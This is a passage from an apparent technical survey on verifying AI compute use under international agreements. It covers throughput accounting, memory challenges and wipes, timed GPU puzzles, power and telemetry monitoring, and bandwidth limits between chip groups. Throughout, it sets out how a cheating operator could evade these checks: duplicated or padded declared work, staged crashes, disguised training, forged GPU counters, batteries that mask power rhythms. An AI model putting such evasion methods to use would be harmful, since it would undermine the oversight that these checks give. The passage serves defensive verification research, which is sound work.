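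The prover could also add undeclared conversations to a batch. Increasing a batch from 40 conversations to 50 adds 25% more work but, on these estimates, raises the minimum time for a pass by only about 10%. A clock accurate to 10% would barely detect the difference. Fingerprints complement timing here because a fingerprint that showed a batch size of 50 would reveal the extra conversations.

A skilled prover could probably fake that fingerprint, and batch-invariant software leaves none. Another problem is that an H100 and an H200 give identical bits, as Cankaya found. The H200 reads its memory about 40% faster, so a prover who secretly installed H200s could finish memory-bound work in 70% of the expected time. Inspectors would have to detect the swap by looking at the chips.

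The network taps can supply some of the missing evidence. In ordinary decoding, each conversation receives one token per pass, so the verifier can roughly estimate how long a pass takes from the rate at which an answer leaves the building. The number of answers leaving at once shows how many declared conversations the servers were handling. Hidden conversations wouldn't appear, but the prover could no longer claim that 88 declared conversations had run in batches of 8 on the same GPU at the same speed. Speculative decoding weakens this check because one pass may produce several tokens. If the verifier can't rule it out, it has to assume the prover used it and lower its estimate of the least time the declared work could have taken.

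The accounting helps re-execution in return. Forging a convincing record of a training run may take a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues point out that if the verifier has already accounted for nearly all the prover's chips, the prover has little computation left for forgery.

### Timing a sample of the declared jobs

A verifier can pick declared jobs at random, rerun them with the declared software on the same type of chip and time them, so it needn't rely on general MFU figures.

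Suppose the verifier does this for 100 equally large jobs and finds that they take 95% of the declared time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The uncertainty in the average is about 2 points either way, so between 3% and 7% of the declared time is unexplained. For the training cluster, which had 5.6 million chip-hours in 11.7 days, 5% would be 280,000 chip-hours. That is far less than the 1.4 million unaccounted for when the verifier knew only that an MFU of 40% was possible.

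The benchmark measures how fast the *declared* software runs, but the prover may have used something faster. Some of Yang and colleagues' imitation kernels ran faster than Nvidia's own while producing the same bits, so a prover could declare the slow version, run the fast one and pass every re-execution test.

The verifier should therefore also try to make the job run faster, or compare it with the best results on similar jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest using public and private records of past MFU, together with theoretical models of the hardware. They also note that a prover may have to submit two versions of its code, one written so that the verifier can check what it does and another that runs at the original speed. The verifier would check that both versions give similar results, then time the second.

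Large training runs are hard to benchmark. A sealed facility with a few racks can time the arithmetic in one training step, but it can't reproduce the delays that occur when 20,000 GPUs combine their results. The verifier could instead repeat a few steps on the prover's own cluster, but the prover controls that cluster's clock speeds and software and has an incentive to make the benchmark run slowly.

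Taps on the compute fabric could help here, because they record when each exchange of gradients happened during the original run. If most steps took 13.3 seconds but a few took 10, the hardware could evidently do a step in 10, and the prover would have to explain why the others took longer. To avoid this, a cheating prover would have to slow every step to about the same speed, including steps with no hidden work. If it managed that, the verifier would still learn nothing from the timings.

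### Slow software, crashes and idle chips

Some operators are inefficient. A strict verifier could credit them only with the time a good operator would have needed. This is simple, but the verifier would end up accusing many honest operators of hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead help a slow operator improve its software, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity. This would mean giving technology to a rival. They think the fee would offset some of the political downside, and that the rival's gain would be limited because training at around 50% utilization is already common and nobody can exceed 100%.

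Other operators may accept low total throughput on purpose, using small batches that waste capacity so that each user gets quick answers. The table of batch sizes suggests a way to test this explanation, which is to check how quickly users get their answers. With a batch of 8, the hardware could deliver up to 135 tokens a second to each user. If the taps show only 21 tokens a second per user, the prover needs another explanation for the low throughput.

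A prover can also hide work by exploiting differences between types of chip in a cluster. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, and a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares that the first server did 100 units of A and the second did 100 of B, so both appear to have been busy for the full hour. But it actually swapped the jobs and did 200 units of each, half of them in secret. The verifier can address this by crediting the prover only for a sensible assignment of jobs to machines, which an honest operator would want to use anyway.

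Breakdowns are common in large training runs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. It still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training, which suggests that a well-run operator should claim no more than roughly 10% as lost time. In the training example, 10% would be 560,000 chip-hours, so the verifier can't accept the prover's claim without checking it.

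A real crash leaves evidence because the servers have to reload the last checkpoint, which a storage tap would record, and then repeat the steps they lost. If the verifier has samples of traffic from before the crash, it can check that the lost steps took place and credit them too. The prover could still stage a crash, but it would have to reload the model and give up some of the time it wanted to hide.

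The best way to handle idle chips is probably to switch them off. The meter then shows that they used no power, and the verifier excludes their hours from the total. Operators won't want to do this for lulls of a few minutes, because loading a large model takes time. The chips would have to stay on during those lulls, with their memory full of data the verifier can check.

### Declaring work that nobody did

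A prover can also close the gap between declared work and what the hardware could do by declaring work it never did. Pointless work is no threat if the chips really perform it, because it uses up time the prover might have spent on something forbidden. The danger is work that appears to need a lot of computation but has a shortcut that needs much less, and Baker and colleagues describe three versions of this.

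The simplest way to cheat is to do a job once and declare it many times. The prover could answer one question, copy the answer for a thousand imaginary customers and claim the time for a thousand answers. Every copy would pass re-execution. The survey's remedy is to look for exact and near duplicates and require that they be rare. Honest services also receive the same questions repeatedly, and many prompts start with the same long instructions. But an efficient operator stores and reuses the results, so the verifier can reasonably credit only the first computation.

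Alternatively, the prover could declare code that contains useless calculations and skip them when it runs the job. For example, the declared model might have extra layers whose output the code multiplies by zero. The verifier's copy would do all the arithmetic and get the declared answer, which the prover got with less work. A compiler can remove some useless calculations, and a language model could search the code for others. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to prevent.

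Another proposed check is whether a trained model is as good as its declared training computation would predict. This could expose a huge exaggeration, but probably not a modest one. If a model's error falls in proportion to the 0.05 power of computation, as early research on language models found, then a prover that claims 50% more computation than it used only has to explain a difference of about 2% in the error, which better data or a different design could easily account for.

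In the last version, the prover builds a large model whose answers a small one can predict, then runs the small model and claims the hours the large one would have needed. The verifier can respond by requiring the large model's intermediate results as well as its answers. The prover then has to run the large model at some point, though one fast prefill pass over the finished text would be enough. A cautious verifier would credit only the time for that pass unless it had evidence that the large model generated the text token by token.

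### Jobs and records outside the formulas

Data centres also use GPUs for weather forecasts, physics simulations and other work with no parameters or tokens to count. A prover could declare a secret training run as one of these. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to other kinds of chips, or replacing them with neural networks that the verifier already knows how to check, though neither option will suit every scientist. They also suggest checking simulations the same way as training, by picking two saved states at random and re-running the computation between them. Timing the re-run would let the verifier estimate the chip-hours for the whole simulation.

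For other programs, the verifier might only be able to establish that the code isn't AI, either from the code or from how data moves between the chips. The verifier also needs to know how long the program should take, because an operator could declare ten hours for a program that ran for one. Unless someone benchmarks the program, its hours should count as unexplained, and an agreement might have to limit how many unexplained hours a cluster can have.

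The same applies to records that the verifier agrees not to examine. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues consider letting customers with small amounts of data vouch for their own use instead of having the operator store that data, but they note that a small customer might not notice if a somewhat smaller model answered its questions. If such customers accounted for 20% of the declared computation, and the prover secretly served them with a model that needed half as much, it would gain 10% of the cluster's working time without falsifying any record the verifier could check.

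## Memory challenges and timed computations that expose spare capacity

Throughput accounting usually leaves some chip-hours unexplained, but the verifier can make those hours harder to use for hidden work. A hidden job needs processor time and enough memory for its model and intermediate results. The verifier can fill the spare memory with its own data or keep the processor busy with puzzles, and use a clock to check that the prover is complying.

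In the 256-GPU example, the 27 GB of free memory on each decode GPU could hold a second model with about 13 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 77 more conversations with the declared model. Filling that memory would prevent both uses.

### Filling the memory

In his system overview, Cankaya describes a memory challenge as a timed question that a machine has to answer about its own contents. To show that a machine has no spare memory, the verifier would proceed as follows:

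1. It establishes how much memory the machine has.
2. It sends the machine random data. Nobody can compress random data, so a gigabyte of it takes up a full gigabyte.
3. The prover writes the data to all the memory that the declared job doesn't use.
4. At a moment the prover can't predict, the verifier demands the blocks stored at randomly chosen addresses.
5. The prover returns the blocks. A late or wrong answer counts as a failure.

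Suppose the prover overwrites 5% of the data to make room for a secret job. Each challenge has a 95% chance of missing the overwritten part, so 100 challenges catch the prover with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the data fills a whole 80 GB GPU, 5% is 4 GB, enough for 2 billion weights. A prover who overwrites only 1% escapes 100 challenges about 37% of the time, but gains less than a gigabyte.

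An honest prover will sometimes answer late too. If one in 1,000 of its answers missed the deadline, it would have a 9.5% chance of being late at least once in 100 challenges. Allowing one failure per 100 challenges would cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, and the verifier would still catch the prover who overwrites 5% in 96% of cases.

The verifier also has to know what is in the memory that the declared job uses. Cankaya suggests challenging the prover to produce data it claims to hold there, such as part of a model's weights. The prover would commit to its answer with a hash, as it does for network traffic, and the sealed facility could check the answer later. Nobody has yet written a protocol that covers enough types of data and lets the prover work more or less normally.

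### Timing the answers

A prover can cheat by storing the verifier's data elsewhere and fetching it on demand. Only the delay reveals this. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and even an exceptionally fast solid-state disk takes about 3 microseconds.

To measure a difference of a microsecond or so, the verifier needs a clock close to the machine. Light takes about a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre and back. The verifier can subtract that constant delay, but not the unpredictable waits at busy switches. Cankaya calculates that a probe right at the server's network connection could tell local memory from remote memory, because the timing difference would be about ten times the noise. The calculation assumes that the server's software bypasses the operating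 system's usual network handling.

As of mid-2026, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier systems measure timing from much closer to the hardware being tested. SAGE, for example, times a GPU from a protected program on the same machine's main processor. This timing works over a short connection inside the server, but the verifier has to trust the processor that runs the program.

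The verifier can use a less precise clock if it only needs to distinguish one group of machines from another. It could treat a whole scale-up domain as one pool of memory, fill all of it at once and use a single probe. Cankaya expects one probe per domain to cost far less than the hardware it monitors, whereas one per server could be expensive. The verifier could also disconnect the machines from one another during the test. This rules out remote fetching without precise timing, but it stops the machines' normal work.

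### Amodo Design's wipe test

A memory wipe uses the same kind of challenge to erase everything a machine holds. The prover overwrites all its memory, and the verifier checks that the new data is there. A secret training run would lose its progress unless the prover had saved a copy somewhere else.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200s. The firm had the machines generate the fill data themselves from a short seed, because filling the roughly 500 TB in a rack over a 400 Gb/s network link would take two to three hours.

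This creates a new way to cheat. A prover who knows the seed can delete the data and recompute whatever the verifier asks for. Amodo Design therefore uses a method that makes each block slow to recompute. The machine produces a long series of 32-byte labels, each one a hash of its own number and several earlier labels:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*pₖ*)),

where *p*₁ to *pₖ* are the earlier labels that label *n* depends on. Some labels, such as the first, are easy to recompute, so the machine discards them and fills its memory only with those that need many hashes. An earlier version of the firm's results left out part of this requirement, and the figures below are the corrected ones.

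Because the machine discards so many labels, it would have to calculate 9.1 trillion of them to fill 130 GiB with 4.4 billion. At 40.9 million hashes a second, that would take about 61 hours.

The firm reduced this by dividing the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel. A smaller piece needs fewer discarded labels for each one it keeps, but its labels are also easier to recompute, so the deadline limits how small the pieces can be. The processor can calculate 40,900 hashes in one millisecond, so the firm made each label in the main memory take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. A cheat whose processor hashed a little over 60% faster could meet that deadline, but the firm chose one millisecond as a generous allowance, and a shorter deadline would leave a wider margin.

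An early version wiped more than 1,900 MB of the Raspberry Pi's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo Design estimates from its measurements on the H200 server that wiping the main and GPU memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes), but it hasn't tested a GB200.

#### Why disks are the bottleneck

The firm's test disk had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB a second over a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of disks would take about 24 hours. If the 15 TB were split across eight such disks and the machine could write to all of them at once, each at the same average rate, wiping would take about three hours. The firm hasn't yet established whether parallel writing works.

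The 43-minute estimate is therefore useful only if the verifier deals with the disks in another way. Anything stored on a connected disk would survive the wipe. A disk can also return data within a millisecond, so the prover could move some of the verifier's data there and keep its secrets in main memory. The prover could use neighbouring servers in the same way, and they can return data even faster, so Amodo Design says everything must be wiped at the same time. It is considering data centres that keep the disks apart from the computing trays, which would fit the small perimeters described earlier, with accelerators inside and disks outside.

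A running machine also needs some memory for its operating system and drivers, and overwriting those makes it crash. The firm expects to get the unwiped memory below 1 GiB with a minimal version of Linux. Network switches also have memory, which the firm has no method for wiping yet.

### Memory exhaustion protocols

*Notes on software-based compute usage verification* (December 2025) is an attempt to formalize this kind of check mathematically. It concerns whether the owner of a GPU can prove that the GPU is doing little besides an approved computation, such as running a permitted model. The note defines a memory exhaustion protocol as an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier over some period, after which the verifier decides whether to report the prover.

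#### The model of the GPU

The simplest version treats the prover as an abstract computer with a fixed amount of memory. A more realistic version has one GPU, an ordinary processor and a disk, with the H100's properties rounded to convenient powers of ten:

| Property | Value in the note |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 100 GB |
| Disk | 1,000 GB |
| Speed from GPU memory to the GPU's cores | about 3,200 GB per second |
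| Speed from disk to GPU memory | 10 GB per second |
| Speed from the verifier to GPU memory | 0.1 GB per second |

In the note's model, as in throughput accounting, a matrix multiplication takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic. The note's figures imply a peak of about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of the H100's actual 16-bit peak, so the model is better for rough reasoning than for setting deadlines. It covers only one GPU, although, according to the note, communication between GPUs matters.

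#### What counts as secure

The security definition depends on a class of computations, *L*, that the verifier is willing to overlook. A protocol is *L*-secure if it has at least a 99% chance of reporting a prover who performs any computation outside *L* other than the approved one. An *L*-secure protocol is *L*-great, in the note's terminology, if it never reports an honest prover and at most doubles the time or memory that the approved computation needs, apart from a fixed start-up overhead.

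For memory checks, *L* is roughly the set of computations that fit in a small fraction of the machine's memory, such as 1%, plus "catalytic" computations, which borrow occupied memory and restore its contents afterwards. According to the note, borrowed memory probably wouldn't help a cheat much, but the definition is too strict, because a prover running an approved model would normally also learn its intermediate results, which could count as forbidden computations. Disguising the calculation could hide these results from the prover, but the note says there is little harm in letting the prover learn them.

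#### Proving that a GPU is doing nothing

In the note's simplest protocol, the verifier fills 99% of the memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end. On the H100 figures, sending the bits would take about 17 minutes, and returning them would take about as long. A prover could also copy the bits elsewhere in the meantime.

A second protocol sends hardly any data:

1. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed. The prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand it until it fills 99% of the memory.
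2. The verifier sends a new 100-bit seed, which the prover expands with a fast function into a second string of the same length.
3. The prover compares the two strings, counts the positions where both have a 1, and reports whether the count is odd or even.
4. The verifier reports the prover if the answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest machine needs.
5. The verifier keeps repeating steps 2 to 4 with fresh seeds.

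The answer is a single bit that depends on all the stored data. A prover that has deleted a large part of the data and can't rebuild it in time has to guess, and will be right half the time. Eight rounds would therefore catch it with probability 99.6%, compared with 99.4% for checking 100 random blocks when 5% of the data is missing. However, each round occupies the GPU, because the GPU has to read all its memory.

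The prover might move part of the data to disk. Reading 100 GB of GPU memory takes at least 32 milliseconds by the note's figures, while fetching 5 GB from disk takes 500 milliseconds, so the delay looks easy to detect. But generating the second string also takes time, which would lengthen the deadline. The author is less confident about stopping the prover from giving part of the calculation to the CPU, and suggests replacing that calculation with a matrix multiplication, which GPUs do far better than CPUs. Nobody had run the protocol on an H100 when the note appeared.

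The note also sketches a protocol for a GPU that is doing approved work. The verifier would scramble the memory and supply a disguised program that can work on the scrambled data without revealing how to unscramble it. The memory would always look random, so the prover couldn't compress it to make room for anything else. The known methods for disguising a program this thoroughly are too slow for the scheme to be practical for now.

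#### The author's doubts

The author warns that the note probably contains major errors, and isn't convinced that the problem needs solving. If the aim is to let two rival states run an approved model, they could put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each GPU together. If the aim is to keep GPUs idle, inspectors can check their power use. The author thinks researchers should first look for problems that a software method would solve better than these simpler methods.

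The objection is convincing for GPUs that can be switched off. It's weaker for an agreement in which each state keeps its chips and runs its own private models, since neither state would want the other's technicians setting up its servers. Memory checks also have a clearer purpose under such an agreement, where they would apply to chips that stay on during short lulls in demand.

### Puzzles that compete for the GPU

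*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of challenge on real GPUs. Three give the GPU a calculation that competes with other work, so a slow answer suggests something else is running. The fourth checks whether a block of data is still in the GPU's memory.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it competes for | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
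| Proof of work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, each step needing the previous result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a result meets a target | Tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory residency | Hash data from a block stored earlier | GPU memory | H100 |

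#### What the calculations revealed

All three calculations took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. On the T4, an older GPU with much less memory than an H100, a model using about 9 GB slowed the proof-of-work test more than a model using 2 GB did. Larger models also slowed the matrix puzzles more. The delay function is slowed mainly by work on the general-purpose cores, so the tests together can give some indication of the type of work competing with them.

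A single proof-of-work result is weak evidence, because the time to find a solution depends on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The verifier needs about 400 solutions to estimate the average time with a standard error of 5%, and even then a hidden job that slowed the puzzles by 10% would raise the average by only two standard errors. The delay function takes nearly the same time on every run, so it needs fewer repetitions.

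Checking the matrix puzzle takes far less computation than solving it. Multiplying two of the 32,768-by-32,768 matrices takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. To check the product, the verifier can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random list of numbers and compare the answers. Five such checks take less than a thousandth as many operations as the multiplication, and in the simplest version a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

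Declared jobs slow the puzzles too, so a slow answer shows a treaty verifier that the GPU is busy but not whether the work was declared. To tell the difference, the verifier would have to know how much delay the declared work should cause, and in an inference service that delay changes with demand.

The prover could also solve the puzzles on another GPU. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which can rule out a different type of GPU but not a second one of the same type. They accept this gap in their threat model, but a treaty verifier couldn't, because a prover might use an idle H100 to answer for a busy one. The verifier would have to challenge every GPU in the perimeter at once and make sure no puzzle could leave the perimeter.

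#### What the memory test revealed

For the fourth test, the researchers stored a 60 GB block in an H100's memory and challenged it at random intervals of up to two minutes. They compared this with keeping the block in the server's main memory, outside the GPU. Over 550 measurements, response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, more than enough to tell the two cases apart, even over a remote connection. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the block, so it pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory and visibly delayed the answers.

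These are large violations. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, a prover who moved only 5% of the block would add about 18 milliseconds, which would be easier to mistake for noise. A 60 GB block also leaves only 20 GB of an 80 GB GPU for declared work. On the decode GPUs in the 256-GPU example, the verifier would have to use a block of 27 GB or less.

Monfared and colleagues say all four tests provide evidence rather than proof. They set no formal thresholds for suspicious delays and give no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They also leave open how a prover might adapt to the tests and how to run continuous checks without disrupting honest work.

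### Wiping between jobs or checking during them

The table compares the downtime of each approach. The wipe times are extrapolated from Amodo Design's tests. Monfared and colleagues measured the results in the last two rows during ten-minute runs with a language model active.

| Method | Time offline | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe of a GB200 tray, without disks | about 43 minutes | Reloading the model afterwards |
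| Wipe including 15 TB of disks | about 24 hours | Reloading the model and any stored data |
| Random checks of a block in GPU memory | none | The memory the block takes up; negligible loss of speed |
| Continuous puzzles | none | Noticeably slower service, more power and some memory |

A 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4% of the machine's time if done weekly, or 3% if done daily. Wiping the disks too would raise the weekly figure to about 14%, which few operators would accept. The machine must also reload the model, which takes the 18 minutes calculated earlier for DeepSeek-R1 over a 10 Gb/s link.

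Checks during a job look more attractive for an inference service. Sending enough random data over a 400 Gb/s link to fill the 27 GB free on each of the 256 GPUs would take a little over two minutes, and the service could keep running meanwhile. The operator would lose some flexibility, since it normally uses free memory to absorb sudden increases in demand. It would need a way to release part of the filled memory to new conversations and declare that it had done so.

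Wipes work better against a long secret training run. A prover might hide a little training inside the declared work for months, but each wipe would destroy the accumulated progress unless the prover smuggled a copy past the taps or kept one in memory that the wipe missed. The amount of unwiped memory therefore matters. If each tray kept one gibibyte, which holds about 500 million weights at two bytes each, 1,250 trays could together preserve a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and the prover could reassemble it over the cluster's network within minutes.

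## Telemetry, power readings and bandwidth limits as cross-checks

A verifier can clamp a power meter onto an existing cable without asking the prover for any data. Unlike memory challenges and wipes, the meter doesn't take up a machine's memory or interrupt its work. The readings put a rough limit on how much work a cluster did and give some evidence of what kind of work it was, but they don't identify the model.

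### From energy to operations

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a catalogue of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, but notes that a load of this size doesn't by itself show that a building contains AI chips. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a building's cooling load mostly gives a second estimate of its power draw.

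At a declared cluster, the verifier knows which chips are inside and can easily tell idle ones from busy ones. Converting energy into a number of operations is much harder. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in their A100 experiments. The number format accounted for most of this range, changing the energy per operation by a factor of up to 13.5, while the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9.

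Suppose re-execution has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic. It could still have cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the verifier has to accept a reading that fits the higher figure. If the true cost was the lower one, the difference could have powered hidden 8-bit work at as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. As a share of the machine's full 16-bit capacity, this gives

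hidden work ≤ *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26.

Here *h* is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it isn't calculating. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's free time, so it can't exceed the throughput accounting limit of (1 − *h*) × 2. The lower of the two limits applies. They meet at *h* = 0.42, where the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity.

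This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the prover at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run, so the most work a meter could miss is between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the limit to about 0.34, but only if the verifier knew the clock speed of the prover's chips. Nobody has a deployable way to measure clock speed from outside, and without it the limit stays near 1. The paper's lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as two particular transformer calculations. All these figures come from the chips' own energy counters, and a meter on the building's supply would be less precise.

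### The rhythm of a training run

Changes in power over time are more informative about the kind of work being done. During training, accelerators draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging gradients, and this cycle often repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated meter readings for a whole facility and searched five-minute recordings for this rhythm. Their method splits each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. It must allow for drift because a slow chip or a busy link changes the speed of real training. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but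 only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The drift-following method detected at least 96% at every amount of drift tested, with a false alarm in 1% of recordings.

One meter makes 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms daily. The verifier would do better to judge a whole day's recordings together. Only one of the eight disguises in the simulations hid training from the method, and it did so in up to 73% of recordings. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs using that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

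The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would cancel a rhythm that repeats every second. Other machinery with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm, and a large enough battery would smooth the rhythm away. Operators have a legitimate reason to install batteries, since swings in power are a problem for the electricity grid. The verifier might therefore have to place its meter between the batteries and the chips. Nobody has tried the method on measurements from a real multi-GPU facility.

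### Sensors on a single GPU

A sensor closer to the chip records much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering training and inference with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), first separated AI from other work, then training from inference, and was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data.

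The best clue was the weight update during training. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less current than during the calculations before it. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the results, so a cheaper instrument would probably be good enough.

They also recorded four kinds of disguised training, which ran 28–69% slower than ordinary training. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a test for the weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

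Kimpson's detector, which learns only from recordings of declared work, instead checks whether the current looks like something the prover declared. In a day of monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was active for only half an hour of that time, and the data can't rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during inference.

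The detector also needs a recording of every permitted job. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms are correct, but they could become a nuisance at a site that often runs new programs. Recordings from a single day aren't enough, because in a rough check, a detector fitted to one day's inference flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions and sometimes run known training to confirm that the alarm still works.

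He also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one hidden training run entirely. The two sets of recordings used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, the 97% accuracy may not carry over to another laboratory's recordings, let alone to a working data centre.

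### Counters inside the GPU

GPUs also measure their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the counters built into Nvidia GPUs once a second. The counters cover processor and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the GPU's connection to its server. They contain no prompts, weights or training data, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

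The data came from 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulations and video processing. The runs used nine GPU models, three for consumers (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090) and six for data centres (two versions each of the A100 and H100, plus the H200 and B200).

A random forest correctly determined whether a GPU was training in 98.2% of 30-second windows. For undisguised work, it was more than 99% accurate even on a GPU model missing from its training data. Its false-positive rate was 3.06%, so if every GPU in the 256-GPU block were serving customers, it would wrongly flag about eight as training at any moment. Detection fell to 43–87% when the operator knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

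The larger problem is that the prover's software reports the readings and could substitute readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings and checks the monitoring software when it starts. The verifier would then have to trust the chip, which Monfared and colleagues designed their timed puzzles to avoid.

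An outside meter can check one of the nine counters, the GPU's reported power. Rahman and Tajdari compared it with readings from a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A treaty verifier could do the same for each rack, and a prover who forged the counters would then have to make them agree with the rack's real power use.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

The verifier could also make large-scale training impractical instead of detecting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another but not to other groups. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out the theory the same year. Training needs much more traffic between copies of a model than inference does, so limiting the links between groups could stop a training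 run that spans several groups while leaving inference almost unaffected.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, tested this on their two servers, which had a 100 Gb/s link between them. They measured the following traffic, leaving out the initial loading of the model:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB per second |
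| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | usually none, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Text generation | about 10 kB per second |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Short video generation | below 1 MB per second |

They propose a limit of 1 MB per second and say that training couldn't finish in a reasonable time under it. They don't report a measured slowdown, and mention a factor of 100 only as an example. A rough estimate from their traffic totals is a slowdown of about 2,000 times. The ordinary training run transferred more than 10 TB, which takes about 1.4 hours at 2 GB per second and 116 days at 1 MB per second.

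#### Training that communicates less

In DiLoCo, each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies combine their changes. This reduced the total traffic to about 100 GB. The monitoring software still detected the spikes, but a hard limit would be much less effective than it would be against ordinary training. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB per second takes 28 hours, so if the calculations still took about 1.4 hours, the run would be only about 20 times slower.

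The limit slows the training of larger models more. Sending DeepSeek-R1's 1.342 TB of gradients would take 15.5 days. With ten-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, training would pause for that long after every 83 minutes of work, making it about 270 times slower. Current methods of this kind therefore don't overcome the limit for frontier models, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better ones might.

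Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem because most of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer who generates the model's attempts on 95% of its chips, which are monitored, and calculates the updates on the other 5% in a secret data centre. The monitored chips would still need frequent copies of the new weights, and a strict bandwidth limit would delay them.

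But honest operators also need to load models. DeepSeek-R1's weights would take as long to arrive as its gradients, so the bandwidth limit needs an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is allowed. How well the limit hinders reinforcement learning then depends on how often the verifier lets new weights through.

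Answers to customers from a rack of 72 GPUs, with the usual labels, can take up about 180 MB per second. A limit of 1 MB per second would be too low for this traffic, but if the traffic were exempt, two groups could exchange gradients disguised as customers' messages. The verifier would probably also need a separate, higher limit for customers' traffic, and taps to check what it contains.

#### Making the limit secure

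The monitor in these experiments was software on the prover's own machines, so the prover could easily falsify its reports. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray of hardware separately, using network cards with their own processors. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's notice, governments could securely install limiters as strict as 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than three years to transfer.

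### How the methods compare with taps

| Method | Cost and time to install | What the verifier learns | Discrepancy it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a rack or building | Fits existing cables | Total load and its rhythm | Supposedly idle chips drawing full power, or a training rhythm during declared inference |
| Current sensor on each GPU | Many sensors, and probably inspectors on site | The type of work on each GPU | Short bursts of training among declared jobs |
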